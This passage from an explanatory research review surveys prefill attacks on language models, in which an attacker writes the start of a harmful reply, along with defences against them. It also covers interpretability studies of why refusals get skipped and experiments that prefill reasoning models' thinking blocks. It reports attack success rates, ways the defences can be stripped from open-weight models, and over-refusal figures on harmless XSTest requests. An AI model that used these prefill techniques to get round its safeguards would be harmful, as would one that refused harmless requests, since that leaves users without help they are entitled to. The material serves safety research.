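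A defence from October 2026, described in *ShallowDefend*, has the same weakness with long prefills. The model decides whether to refuse or answer before writing its reply. To test this, the researchers forced a decision to refuse, then prefilled a harmful reply after it. Without the special training, a few tokens erased most of the safety that the decision had provided. With the training, a Llama model's protection faded gradually, but a Qwen3 model gained little. The researchers treat this as a limit of the method, which they designed for attackers who control only the user's messages.

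### Checking again partway through

Zhang and colleagues' own defence doesn't change the model's parameters. About every 100 tokens, the software copies the conversation, adds the marker that opens the assistant turn to the copy, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software shows it and stops the original reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original reply.

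This works because safety training taught the model to refuse immediately after that marker. In the notation of the sum over openings, the harmful text moves from the reply into $x$, and the model writes a new opening. Even a shallow refusal then helps, because the model is back at the one place where it reliably refuses.

On Gemma-2-9B, the inserted marker restored refusals in 79% to 94% of cases after 500 harmful tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time after the same number of tokens. Asking Gemma whether its previous answer was harmful caught at least 95% of cases, but it also wrongly flagged 20.6% of the XSTest requests, compared with 6.2% for the marker. The marker was less effective on models with weaker safety training, such as one distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A second version of the defence, which reads the model's internal state at the marker, caught nearly every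 case.

Another approach lets the model take back what it has written. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) describes an earlier method in which the model writes a special reset token that discards everything before it. This is wasteful if the problem is one sentence in a long and otherwise useful answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) trained models to signal how many tokens to remove. The software deletes that many from the text the user sees, and the model continues from there.

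The model still conditions on the deleted words, so it has to learn to continue safely despite them. Sel and colleagues first inserted harmful passages into 300,000 good answers and trained models to retract the passages and resume the original text. In a second stage, the models wrote their own answers, which another model scored. Safe answers and successful corrections each earned 1 point. Uncorrected violations lost 1 point, and needless retractions lost half a point to discourage models from retracting everything.

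They trained five models with one to nine billion parameters. When an attack inserted harmful material partway through, the rate of harmful answers fell from 68–81% to 3–7%. For ordinary harmful requests, it fell from about 25% to 1–2%. Scores on knowledge and mathematics tests hardly changed. The training took about 800 GPU-hours per model, far more than training on a few hundred recovery examples takes.

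Much of this protection depends on the retraction signal. When the researchers prevented one model from using it, the rate of harmful answers to ordinary requests rose from 1% to 18%, close to the 24% rate for the model without the training.

Bach and colleagues tried a third kind of intervention, which compares the trained model with its base model at each step and lowers the scores of tokens that the base model favours more. With four prefilled tokens, this cut the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 47.5% to 0.2%, while its MMLU score fell only from 68.0% to 66.8%. Because this method requires running two models at once, the researchers also built a similar correction into training, which cut the number of successful attacks by 48% to 98%, depending on the model and the attack.

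All defences that act while the model writes work only if the operator keeps them on. A company that serves a model from its own computers can do this, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove the checks or show the retracted text, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge of their own method. The defences can therefore be removed where prefilling is easiest, because people with full control of the assistant turn also control the software around it.

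### More varied practice

For open-weight models, the protection has to be in the parameters, and several groups have tried to improve on the original recovery examples. Lyu and colleagues point out that harmful text can also be inserted after a reply has started with a refusal, and that even a short passage there can redirect the model. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from such passages. For each training example, they tried 32 positions in a refusal and chose the one where the model was most likely to continue harmfully. The trained model was much better at recovering from later insertions but no better with ordinary prefills, and its attack success rate still reached 21.2% with prefills of 100 tokens.

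*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) combines recovery examples with interference in the part of the model's internal activity linked to refusal, so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, argue that any fixed collection of bad beginnings covers too few of the ways a model can go wrong. They collected unsafe passages from reasoning models' own chains of thought and trained the models to recover from them. The models then resisted most attacks much better, but they recovered in just 23.5% and 37% of cases when a prefilled chain of thought became harmful gradually.

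In *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (October 2026), Pang, Hao and colleagues tried to make a model behave safely throughout a reply by giving it a character, rather than by training it on recovery examples. They had a larger model, Qwen3-Max, invent a kind, honest and principled person and answer about 600 questions from personality tests and a survey of values as that person. Qwen3-Max also turned the questions into everyday situations, such as turning "I make friends easily" into a question about attending a community event after moving to a new neighbourhood. The training data included only 240 refusals of harmful requests, written in the same character.

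For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on ordinary conversations and plain refusals of the same 240 requests. They then prefilled each answer to three sets of harmful requests with one agreeable sentence. The table shows the average attack success rate, in percent.

| Model | Before training | Plain refusals | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 59.6 | 41.3 | 19.6 |
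| Gemma-2-2B base | 75.9 | 65.1 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 70.4 | 42.6 | 16.5 |
| LRC-4B base | 24.7 | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 22.5 | 17.2 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2.0 | 6.7 | 1.9 |

On all four base models, the character training cut the rate to less than half of what plain refusals achieved. Most of that training had nothing to do with refusing, so a model can evidently learn some resistance to prefilling without practising recovery. Among the instruction-tuned models, however, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct became more vulnerable and Qwen3-4B-Instruct stayed about the same. Pang and colleagues suggest that such models already have a character, which the new training has to overwrite.

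The character training also reduced over-refusal, but it remained too common. Llama-3.1-8B fully answered 54% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 30% after training on plain refusals. Part of the improvement came with reduced safety. Without the everyday situations in its training data, Gemma-2-2B had an attack success rate of only 4.4% under prefilling, but it fully answered just 9.6% of the harmless requests. Adding those situations raised the attack success rate to 23.3% and the share of harmless requests fully answered to 42.0%.

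A single agreeable sentence is also a milder test than the hundreds of harmful tokens used on Gemma-2-9B, and Pang and colleagues did not compare their method with recovery training. It is still unknown whether a trained character would persist that far into a harmful answer.

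## What happens inside the model when a refusal is skipped

The experiments so far compared what models write with and without a prefill, so they can't show whether a model that skips a refusal failed to register the harm in the request or registered it and complied anyway. Kwon, who ran the trials of harmless openings, also examined the internals of Qwen2.5-1.5B and several other small open-weight models. These models still registered the harm, and the prefill seems to override the refusal through the same conditioning on earlier text that shapes everything a model writes.

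### Reading a hidden state

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers, 28 of them in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each token's position. It does this in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, weighted by how much each one contributes. A feed-forward step then processes each position separately. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's hidden state at the latest position.

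Nobody can read a hidden state by eye, but a linear probe can test whether it contains a particular piece of information. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Kwon chose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that harmful requests scored close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0. The probe used the hidden state at the last token before the reply.

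Qwen2.5-1.5B refused only 3% of harmful requests with the agreeable prefill, and the harmful requests it answered had an average score of 0.975. The average was 0.966 for the harmful requests it refused without a prefill, and 0.055 for harmless requests. In three other models with 1.7 to 3.8 billion parameters, the harmful requests they answered averaged between 0.907 and 0.981.

The prefill could not have lowered these scores. Attention only reaches backwards, so the hidden state at any position depends only on the tokens up to that point. The request comes before the prefilled words, so its hidden states are identical with or without them. Kwon acknowledges that this half of the result follows from how the models are built. The measurement also shows that the model represents the harm strongly, and that the requests it answers score no lower on the probe than the ones it refuses.

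The harm signal still affects refusals when the prefill is weaker. Kwon used an opening that only acknowledged the question, then paired requests that Qwen refused with requests that it answered and compared their probe scores. Picking the refused request by its score was right 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that a strongly agreeable opening outweighs the signal without removing its influence. The evidence is moderate because the test covered only 70 requests.

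### Putting the signal back

If a hidden state is a list of numbers, a direction is another list of the same length. Adding a multiple of the direction $d$ pushes the hidden state towards whatever $d$ represents:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Kwon used this method to put the harm signal, or the refusal itself, back into prefilled replies. Each attempt needed a control, because disturbing a model's hidden states may by itself make the model abandon a harmful answer. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B refused despite the prefill.

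| Change | Refused | Control | Refused in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the hidden state at the start of the reply with the average for harmful requests | 100 | Use the average for harmless requests | 100 |
| Add the harm direction throughout the reply | 48 | Add random directions of the same size | 14 |
| Add the model's own refusing state over the first half | 74 | Add a random direction of the same size | 0 |

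The perfect score in the first row is the least informative because the average for harmless requests worked just as well. Any large disturbance at that point therefore breaks the harmful continuation, and the model falls back on refusing.

The harm direction restored more refusals than random directions did on average, but some of its effect came merely from disturbing the model. The 14% is an average over 24 random directions, which individually restored between 0% and 60% of refusals. When Kwon found the harm direction using one set of requests and tested it on another, it restored 42% of refusals, compared with 13% for random directions.

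The effect depended on position. Adding the harm direction over the first half of the reply brought refusals back to 42%, about the same as adding it everywhere (41%). When it was added over the second half, refusals reached only 6%, even at double strength. But the "reply" in this test was only 22 tokens long, including the four-token prefill, so the first half is the prefill plus about seven tokens. When Kwon left the prefill's positions alone and changed only the tokens after them, refusals never rose above 3%. The result fits the idea of shallow safety alignment, though a window of several tokens mattered more than the first token, which restored only 9% by itself.

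How hard a prefill was to undo also depended on its wording. The harm direction restored 86% of refusals after a one-word prefill, but at most 12% after a long one that promised detail.

To find the refusing state, Kwon averaged the hidden states over the early part of normal refusals, did the same for prefilled replies, and took the difference. Adding this difference to the hidden states during replies to 100 new requests restored 74% of refusals. With the same prefill, refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. In Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, the same method restored 69% of refusals.

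This is the most effective of the selective changes but the hardest to interpret. The averages come from positions where the model was writing a refusal, so adding them to the hidden states may be much like prefilling one. The result shows that the first few hidden states can determine whether the model refuses, but it tells us less about how an agreeable prefill leads it to comply.

### The same cut in a model without safety training

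A prefill might keep a model on a harmful course by suppressing a safety mechanism that would otherwise intervene. Or the model might simply be continuing a text in which a refusal has become unlikely. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) gives the second explanation. Lost refusals and reasoning gains could have the same cause under the second explanation but not the first, because "Let's think step by step" doesn't suppress a safety mechanism when it improves a model's arithmetic.

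Kwon tested this by blocking attention to the prefill from the early part of the reply that followed it. In every layer, Kwon set the attention weights on the prefilled tokens to zero and scaled up the others so that each position's weights still added up to 1. The prefilled tokens had received about 8% of the attention on average. As a control, Kwon blocked attention to other tokens in the prompt that had received about the same amount.

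In the safety-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cut raised the refusal rate from 3% to 24%, while the rate with the control was 1%. Kwon then repeated the test on base models, which had no refusal training for a prefill to overcome. The table gives the percentage of replies that an automatic rule classified as containing harmful content.

| Model | No cut | Early attention to prefill cut | Same amount cut elsewhere | Late attention to prefill cut |
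|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, safety-trained | 51 | 18 | 50 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | 64 | 25 | 64 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 68 | 30 | 66 | 68 |

The cut reduced harmful content by 39 points in the small base model and by 33 points in its safety-trained version. If the prefill worked by suppressing a safety mechanism, the cut should have had little effect on the base models. Kwon concludes that the prefill works mainly by ordinary conditioning. Safety training determines what the model does once the link is cut. The safety-trained model sometimes goes back to refusing, while the base model's answer just gets worse.

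Safety training does leave some trace of its own. When the cut makes the next word of a compliant answer less likely, the lost probability has to go to other tokens. Kwon measured how much of it went to words that begin a refusal:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{rise in } p(\text{refusal})}{\text{fall in } p(\text{compliance})}$$

The share of the lost probability that went to refusal was 0.24 in the safety-trained model and 0.03 in the base model. The safety-trained model therefore has a pull towards refusal that the base model largely lacks, but three-quarters of its lost probability went elsewhere. Kwon can't say whether this pull is a suppressed mechanism becoming active again or just the next most likely thing to write. In a similar test, the feed-forward steps also helped sustain the compliant text in both models, but there was almost no pull towards refusal in either.

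The base-model control is good evidence that the prefill does not need a safety mechanism to act on. It is weaker evidence that nothing else happens in a safety-trained model, where ordinary conditioning and active suppression could both be at work. The comparison cut is also an imperfect control because it removed attention to tokens in the prompt, which lie further back than the prefill. Removing attention to the words just written may derail any sentence, harmful or not. Kwon checked for this by looking at whether the text became repetitive, which would miss a reply that wandered off the subject in varied words.

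Despite their name, the base models may also have had some safety training. According to *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, three base models refused an average of 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Readers pointed out that developers had included instruction data in the original training of Qwen2, the predecessor of Kwon's main model. If Qwen2.5's base version learned some refusals this way, it would differ less clearly from the chat version. The share of 0.03 suggests it did not learn many.

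All of this comes from one independent researcher, Kwon, who worked mostly with models under four billion parameters. Kwon counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so some evasive replies may have been counted as answers. But Kwon also read 48 prefilled replies that contained none of these phrases, and 45 had substantive harmful content, so miscounting probably doesn't explain the main effect.

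A bigger worry is that the clearest sign of recovery in the small models, the return of refusals, did not carry over to the larger, safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B. The prefill lowered that model's refusal rate only from 98% to 24%. Cutting early attention to the prefill then removed the remaining harmful content, but the refusal rate stayed low, at 20%. This fits Kwon's view that refusing is only one of the things a model may fall back on.

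Epifantsev and colleagues found that a model can skip a refusal even without an agreeable opening. They estimated at each layer which token Llama-3.1-8B was likely to output next. On open questions about hazardous knowledge, the usual first word of a refusal became gradually more probable from about the eleventh layer. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the correct letter became the most likely token between layers 15 and 18, and the refusal word never became more probable.

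They then disabled the ten attention heads (parallel units that carry out attention within a layer) that most promoted the answer letters. The correct letter's probability fell from 0.77 to about 0.64, and the refusal word's rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads changed little. The refusal word's recovery was small, and even smaller in Qwen3-8B, but it suggests that any continuation can displace a refusal if it becomes likely enough.

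Conditioning is also the natural explanation for the reasoning gains, which appeared in base models such as the original GPT-3 and PaLM 2-L. Kwon's control makes it more plausible that the reasoning gains and the lost refusals share a cause, because it removes the main reason to think that lost refusals need a special explanation. But "conditioning" covers almost any influence of earlier text on later text. Kwon did not run a direct comparison, which would block a model's attention to "Let's think step by step" while it worked on an arithmetic problem, to see whether accuracy fell and whether only the early tokens mattered.

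### One refusal direction or several

Kwon's results complicate an influential earlier finding. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the hidden states controls refusal. They found it by subtracting one average from another:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state over a set of requests. Removing this direction made models much less likely to refuse harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

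Kwon took the 70 harmful requests with the weaker prefill and looked for a direction in the hidden state that separated the refused ones from the answered ones. The best single direction ranked a refused request above an answered one 73% of the time, while a probe that used the whole hidden state did so about 85% of the time. Adding a direction of this kind restored few refusals or none. Disabling any one of the model's 336 attention heads didn't lower its normal refusal rate. Kwon concludes that the decision is spread over many directions, at least in the Qwen models. In SmolLM2, which is weaker at refusing, one direction did as well as the full probe.

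The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, while Kwon held the harm constant. A direction can turn refusal on or off in general without explaining why a model refuses or complies after a particular prefill. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* draws a related distinction. Pushing a model along a harmfulness direction can make it treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas pushing it along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing its judgement of the harm.

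In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests. Some requests were dangerous, while others were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Most pairs fell between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction changed how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing details. A single direction can therefore work well for controlling refusal even if it poorly describes how refusal works.

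Adding a fixed refusal direction is also a poor defence against prefills. Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) tested this in *J-Anchor* on three open-weight models with roughly four to eight billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate on one set of harmful requests fell only from 65.2% to 42.8%. Its over-refusal on XSTest rose from 7.6% to 60.8%. The other two models became slightly more vulnerable.

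Their own method depends on how the signals change during a prefill. They estimated how strongly each hidden state pointed towards words of refusal, such as "sorry", and words about harm, such as "illegal". Both signals weakened as the prefill went on. By its end, the refusal signal had dropped to the level typical of harmless conversations, but the harm signal had not. This extends Kwon's observation, since Kwon's main probe measured harm only before the reply began.

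The fading doesn't show how the prefill works. Kwon found that a harm signal at the start of the reply fell from 2.80 to 0.22 with the agreeable prefill, but it fell further, to −0.82, with an opening that promised a fun fact. A hidden state partly reflects the word at its own position, so a weak signal there may just mean that the word is unrelated to harm or refusal.

The J-Anchor software records both signals just before the reply. If they suggest a harmful request, and only then, it raises the refusal signal whenever that signal falls too low. This check matters because Kwon had found that adding the harm direction everywhere, including over the request, made the model refuse 40% of harmless requests. With J-Anchor, the attack success rate on the same harmful requests fell to 1.0% or less in all three models, and it stayed just as low after prefills of 500 tokens. Over-refusal on XSTest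 rose by no more than four points.

Random directions were much less effective in Llama and the two Qwen models tested, where short prefills still succeeded 34.5% to 49.5% of the time. But in Gemma 4, random directions cut the rate to 0.3%, so disturbance alone may explain J-Anchor's success there.

### Classifiers that read only the request

A prefill can't affect a classifier whose input comes only from the user's request. The classifier can be a probe on the model's hidden states over the request, or a separate program that screens requests before they reach the model. Kwon notes that companies already use such programs.

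Kwon's probe flagged every harmful request in the test and no ordinary harmless ones, but this shows only that it can tell those two sets apart. It was much less reliable with unfamiliar wording. Harmful requests phrased like its training examples scored 0.97 on average, while those from XSTest scored only 0.49. It also flagged 12% of XSTest's harmless requests. Training the probe on a second source of harmful requests raised the average score for XSTest's harmful requests to 0.89, but also raised the share of harmless ones it flagged to 64%.

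Attacks that change the request, however, also change what the classifier reads. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks can suppress the harm and refusal signals before the model begins its reply. Zhang and colleagues found that hidden states right after the request did not always separate harmful conversations from harmless ones. The states separated much more clearly when the assistant marker was inserted again after some of the reply, as their defence does. A classifier that waits for part of the reply has more evidence, but a prefill can then affect what it reads.

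A request classifier, like the defences that act while a model writes, works only if the operator keeps it on. Struppek and colleagues note that closed models typically rely on external defences, while open-weight models must rely mostly on internal safeguards.

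## Writing the start of a reasoning model's thoughts

Developers train reasoning models to think step by step without the prompt "Let's think step by step" that earlier models needed. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual methods. One is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which makes the model more likely to use openings that lead to correct answers, as it did with Olmo. The other is training on chains of thought written by a stronger reasoning model, which is how DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models.

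### A second place to prefill

A reasoning model's reply begins with a thinking block, which holds the chain of thought between an opening and a closing marker. The final answer follows, usually with a short solution.

Anyone who controls the assistant turn can write inside this block too. They can supply a complete thought and close the block, or supply part of a thought and leave the block open. They can also wait until the model is about to close the block and add more words instead. These added words come mid-reply but otherwise work like any other prefill.

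The sum over openings also applies to whole thoughts. Without a prefill, the probability of a reply is an average over the thoughts the model might write, weighted by how likely each one is. Prefilling a complete thought replaces that average with the reply's probability given that thought, while prefilling only the start limits the average to thoughts that begin with the prefilled text.

Some researchers put safety reminders in a model's thinking block. Others write in the block to study accuracy and cost, mostly with open-weight models, because companies seldom let outsiders write in the thinking blocks of closed models.

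### An empty thought

Ma and colleagues filled the thinking block of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking," and closed it. The model then skipped the long search that normally comes first, in which it tries approaches, checks them and abandons the bad ones, and went straight to its final solution. The model usually still works out the solution itself in steps.

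With no limit on length, the empty thought cut token use by a factor of two to five. The model did as well as with normal thinking on two sets of theorem-proving tasks, but with one attempt per problem it generally did worse on the other five benchmarks, which covered mathematics and programming.

The researchers then gave both methods the same token limit. When a reply reached it, the software closed the thinking block if it was still open and made the model state a final answer. With a limit of 700 tokens, the model scored 51.3% with the empty thought and 28.9% with normal thinking on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems. The empty thought generally stayed ahead up to about 3,000 tokens, but at around 3,500, normal thinking was better on a single attempt.

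The result at 700 tokens reflects the effect of interruption more than the value of thinking. A limit that low will often stop the normal model partway through its search and force it to guess, whereas the other method has a good chance of finishing. When tokens are scarce, a short, complete solution is more useful than half of a long one.

Ma and colleagues also generated many replies to each problem and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ replies is correct. If $c$ of $n$ replies are correct, then

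$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that all $k$ replies are incorrect. With two correct replies out of ten, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is about 78%.

The empty thought did better on pass@k. With a limit of 3,500 tokens and many replies per problem, it reached 53.7% on AIME 2025, a harder competition, compared with 40.0% for normal thinking. But pass@k counts a problem as solved if any reply is right, even if nobody can tell which one. In theorem proving, a program can check each proof, and there the researchers matched the accuracy of normal thinking with a quarter of the tokens and a seventh of the waiting time. Without a checker, a majority vote on AIME 2025 gave 33.3% with the empty thought and 30.0% with normal thinking, a difference of one problem out of 30.

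Other models lost much more. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried the empty thought on three of them. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Model | Normal thinking | Empty thought |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 73.3% (14,142) | 46.7% (7,980) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 70.0% (15,161) | 34.7% (6,200) |
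| Qwen3-32B | 81.3% (12,720) | 25.3% (2,511) |

The limit here was 10,000 tokens with the empty thought and 32,768 without it. This difference can't explain much of Qwen3's loss, since its replies averaged only a quarter of the lower limit.

Qwen3's developers had trained it to answer without thinking when asked, and it largely stopped reasoning. The other two models, which had no such training, kept reasoning for thousands of tokens after a sentence stating that they had finished. On the mathematics problems, the researchers ran these two without their usual chat markers, which may have made the models more likely to ignore the closed thinking block.

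### One more "Wait"

The opposite intervention makes a model think for longer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-32B on only 1,000 problems, each with a chain of thought from a Google reasoning model. Whenever the trained model was about to end its thoughts, the software suppressed the closing marker and could add the word "Wait". The model then often went back over its work.

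Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50% to 57% as the software added "Wait" to the model's reasoning more times. Beyond that, accuracy levelled off, and the model could get stuck in loops. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their small training set activated an ability the model already had, since 1,000 examples seem too few to teach one.

They also tested whether the choice of word mattered. The model scored 53.3% when "Wait" replaced the closing marker. It scored 50.0% with "Hmm", with "Alternatively" or with the marker removed and nothing added, the same as with no intervention. The difference is one of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, so it is weak evidence that "Wait" works better. The rise from 50% to 57% is also only two problems.

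*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) found that later repetitions of "Wait" could undo earlier gains. The trained model's score went up at the fourth "Wait" and down at the fifth, because the model kept changing its answer to the same problem. Asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, a model first chose 9.11, switched to 9.8 after one "Wait", and went back to 9.11 after the next. Someone who doesn't know the right answer therefore can't tell when to stop adding "Wait".

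Wu also added "Wait" to the finished replies of four other models. The score of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B stayed at 77.8% after one "Wait" and after two, and the model gave the same answer about 98% of the time. The score of Qwen2.5-72B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, rose from 15.6% to 18.9%.

Muennighoff and colleagues had reported that accuracy rises steadily with the length of the thoughts. Wu attributes most of that rise to the part of their method that cuts thoughts short. If cutting thoughts off at 500 tokens makes most answers wrong and cutting them off at 8,000 makes few wrong, accuracy will rise with length even if thinking past the model's natural stopping point doesn't help.

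Wang and colleagues prevented three models from writing "wait", "hmm", "but" and other words that often introduce a recheck. The models' thoughts on AIME 2024 became 16% to 26% shorter, and accuracy rose or fell by no more than two points. The models still checked their work, but less often.

Models sometimes stop reasoning too soon. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) describes models that reason for less time when a long input accompanies the problem. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to these shortened thoughts on olympiad problems improved accuracy in both models tested, and improved it more when the long input was removed before the model continued. "Wait" probably helps more when the model has left more useful work undone, which would explain why it did nothing for R1-Distill.

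### Someone else's thoughts

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) put actively unhelpful text into the thinking block, whereas an empty thought or a "Wait" contains nothing false. They left the block open, so the model could still change course. They tested five R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of problems in mathematics, science and programming.

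The inserted thoughts were of four kinds: empty rambling, a solution to an unrelated problem, a solution to a slightly altered version of the question, and a wrong solution to the actual question. To get plausible mistakes, the researchers collected wrong solutions from a much smaller model.

The researchers first showed the models each thought and asked whether it was useful. The models tended to ignore the question and solve the problem instead, so the researchers prefilled the thinking block with the start of a sentence about judging the thought. With this prefill, most of the models recognised rambling and irrelevant thoughts very reliably. They were much worse at spotting thoughts that contained mistakes, which takes about as much work as solving the problem.

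Recognising a bad thought did not help much when it was already in the model's own thinking block. All the models normally averaged above 70% accuracy. Every kind of insertion lowered this, and in the worst case a model lost 92% of its original accuracy. Complete thoughts that were irrelevant were among the most damaging, although they were among the easiest to recognise.

Larger models did worse with short interruptions. When the researchers inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant thought, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.3 times as high as the 70-billion one. Two other families of reasoning models showed a similar pattern.

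The researchers read 30 replies in which the largest model got the right answer after such an interruption, and 30 in which it did not. In 16 of the successes, the model noticed during its thoughts that it was on the wrong problem. In nine, it finished the irrelevant thought and then solved the real problem in its final answer, and in five it was right by luck. In 28 of the failures, it carried on with the irrelevant problem. It stopped to reconsider at least once in 29 of the failures, but it was checking its work on the wrong problem.

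Adding an instruction to look for mistakes had almost no effect. Ending the inserted thought with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points when the thought was mistaken or was a complete solution to an altered question, and by 2 to 13 points in other cases. Accuracy in the first two cases still reached at most about half its normal level.

These results make sense if the model treats the inserted text as its own earlier work. It learned to double-check from chains of thought that addressed the right problem, so it has had much more practice at finding calculation errors than at noticing that it is answering the wrong question. Yang and colleagues don't test this idea, and it doesn't explain why the larger models did worse.

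### Content and length

A longer thought contains more information than a shorter one and gives the model more tokens to process before it answers. To separate the effects of these two differences, a researcher can replace the thought with filler of the same length.

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) did this with BAGEL, a model that writes a thought before it draws a picture. Each of the 215 prompts described something without naming it. Another model scored the pictures from 0 to 2 against the correct explanation. The filler was general advice about photography.

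| Text in the thinking block | Average words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.88 |
| Filler | 139 | 0.83 |
| BAGEL's own thoughts | 131 | 1.27 |
| One sentence from an unrelated language model | 30 | 1.24 |
| The correct explanation | 37 | 1.51 |

The gain from thinking splits into a part due to content and a part due to length:

$$1.27 - 0.88 = (1.27 - 0.83) + (0.83 - 0.88) = 0.44 - 0.05$$

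Added length did not help and may have hurt slightly. Filler did not help two other image generators either. The unrelated language model had no exposure to BAGEL, but its single sentence helped about as much as BAGEL's own thoughts, which were more than four times as long. Human annotators did not confirm that the correct explanation worked better than BAGEL's thoughts, so that difference is doubtful.

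Knowing what to draw accounted for most of the benefit. Putting only the object's name in the block raised the score by 0.33 when BAGEL named the object correctly, and by 0.05 when the name was wrong. BAGEL's thoughts could also mislead it. On one prompt about a bird that stands for French heritage, it ended up with a spaniel in a palace. Xu and colleagues conclude that the image generator uses a thought as a description of the picture, though they add that finding the right description may still take reasoning.

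This applies only partly to text models. An image generator needs the thought to specify what to draw, and after that there is little left to work out. In a text model, the same network writes the thought and the answer, and each step can use the result of the previous one. Extra tokens might also help regardless of their meaning, because the model does some computation at every position.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that two early models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than when they answered directly. Filler sometimes helps more recent models. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a string of numbers before an immediate answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics from 45% to 51%. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites a larger gain for Gemini 3 Pro, from 18% to 34%, on questions that require three linked facts. It also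 found that the benefit grows with the length of the filler, then levels off and declines.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models by prefilling their replies with filler followed by the word "Answer:". The best gains were 13 points, well short of a real chain of thought. Results depended heavily on the filler. For Qwen3-235B, the kinds that hurt multiplication most when the prompt had no worked examples helped most when it had ten. A larger Qwen model gained 1.5 points from Fibonacci numbers, but its score fell from 90.6% to almost zero with lists of animals or fruits, as it abandoned the short answer format and rambled.

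So the gain from filler isn't purely an effect of length either. In one multiplication test, the gain remained even when the researchers stopped the filler positions from attending to the question, so those positions can't have been working on the problem.

In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest equivalent of the BAGEL experiment for long mathematical reasoning. They collected three models' thoughts on AIME 2025, altered them, and gave them back with the prefill "Thus, the answer is", so that the models had to answer immediately. With the original thoughts, the models scored 78% to 91%. With random words or tokens instead, they scored 0% to 13%, not much better than the 0% to 4% with no thoughts.

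Surprisingly little of the thoughts' content was useful. Shuffling their lines hardly affected the mathematics scores, though it lowered programming scores by two to ten points. In another mathematics test, hiding all the letters raised accuracy by 4.7 points, while hiding all the digits reduced it to zero.

One weakness is that the original thoughts usually contain the answer, and a model can copy it without following any of the reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) helps show how much this matters. On GSM8K, accuracy was 95% with a complete chain of thought and 6% with the question alone. Replacing only the final sentence, which states the answer, with neutral filler lowered accuracy to an average of 69%. Roughly 26 of the 89 points that the chain of thought added therefore depended on the stated answer, and the other 63 on the steps before it.

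Text models too, then, benefit mostly from what their thoughts contain. Filler gives recent models some help on short problems, but nobody has shown that it can replace a long calculation.

### Steering a habit

In 2022, text-davinci-002 needed a suitable opening to reason, even when it had room to do so, whereas newer reasoning models are hard to stop from reasoning. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) switched off the thinking mode of recent models and still found reasoning in the visible answer in 99.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's replies to open-ended questions. Across five models, a strict instruction to give only the answer worked about 40% of the time on such questions, and accuracy fell by about 15 points.

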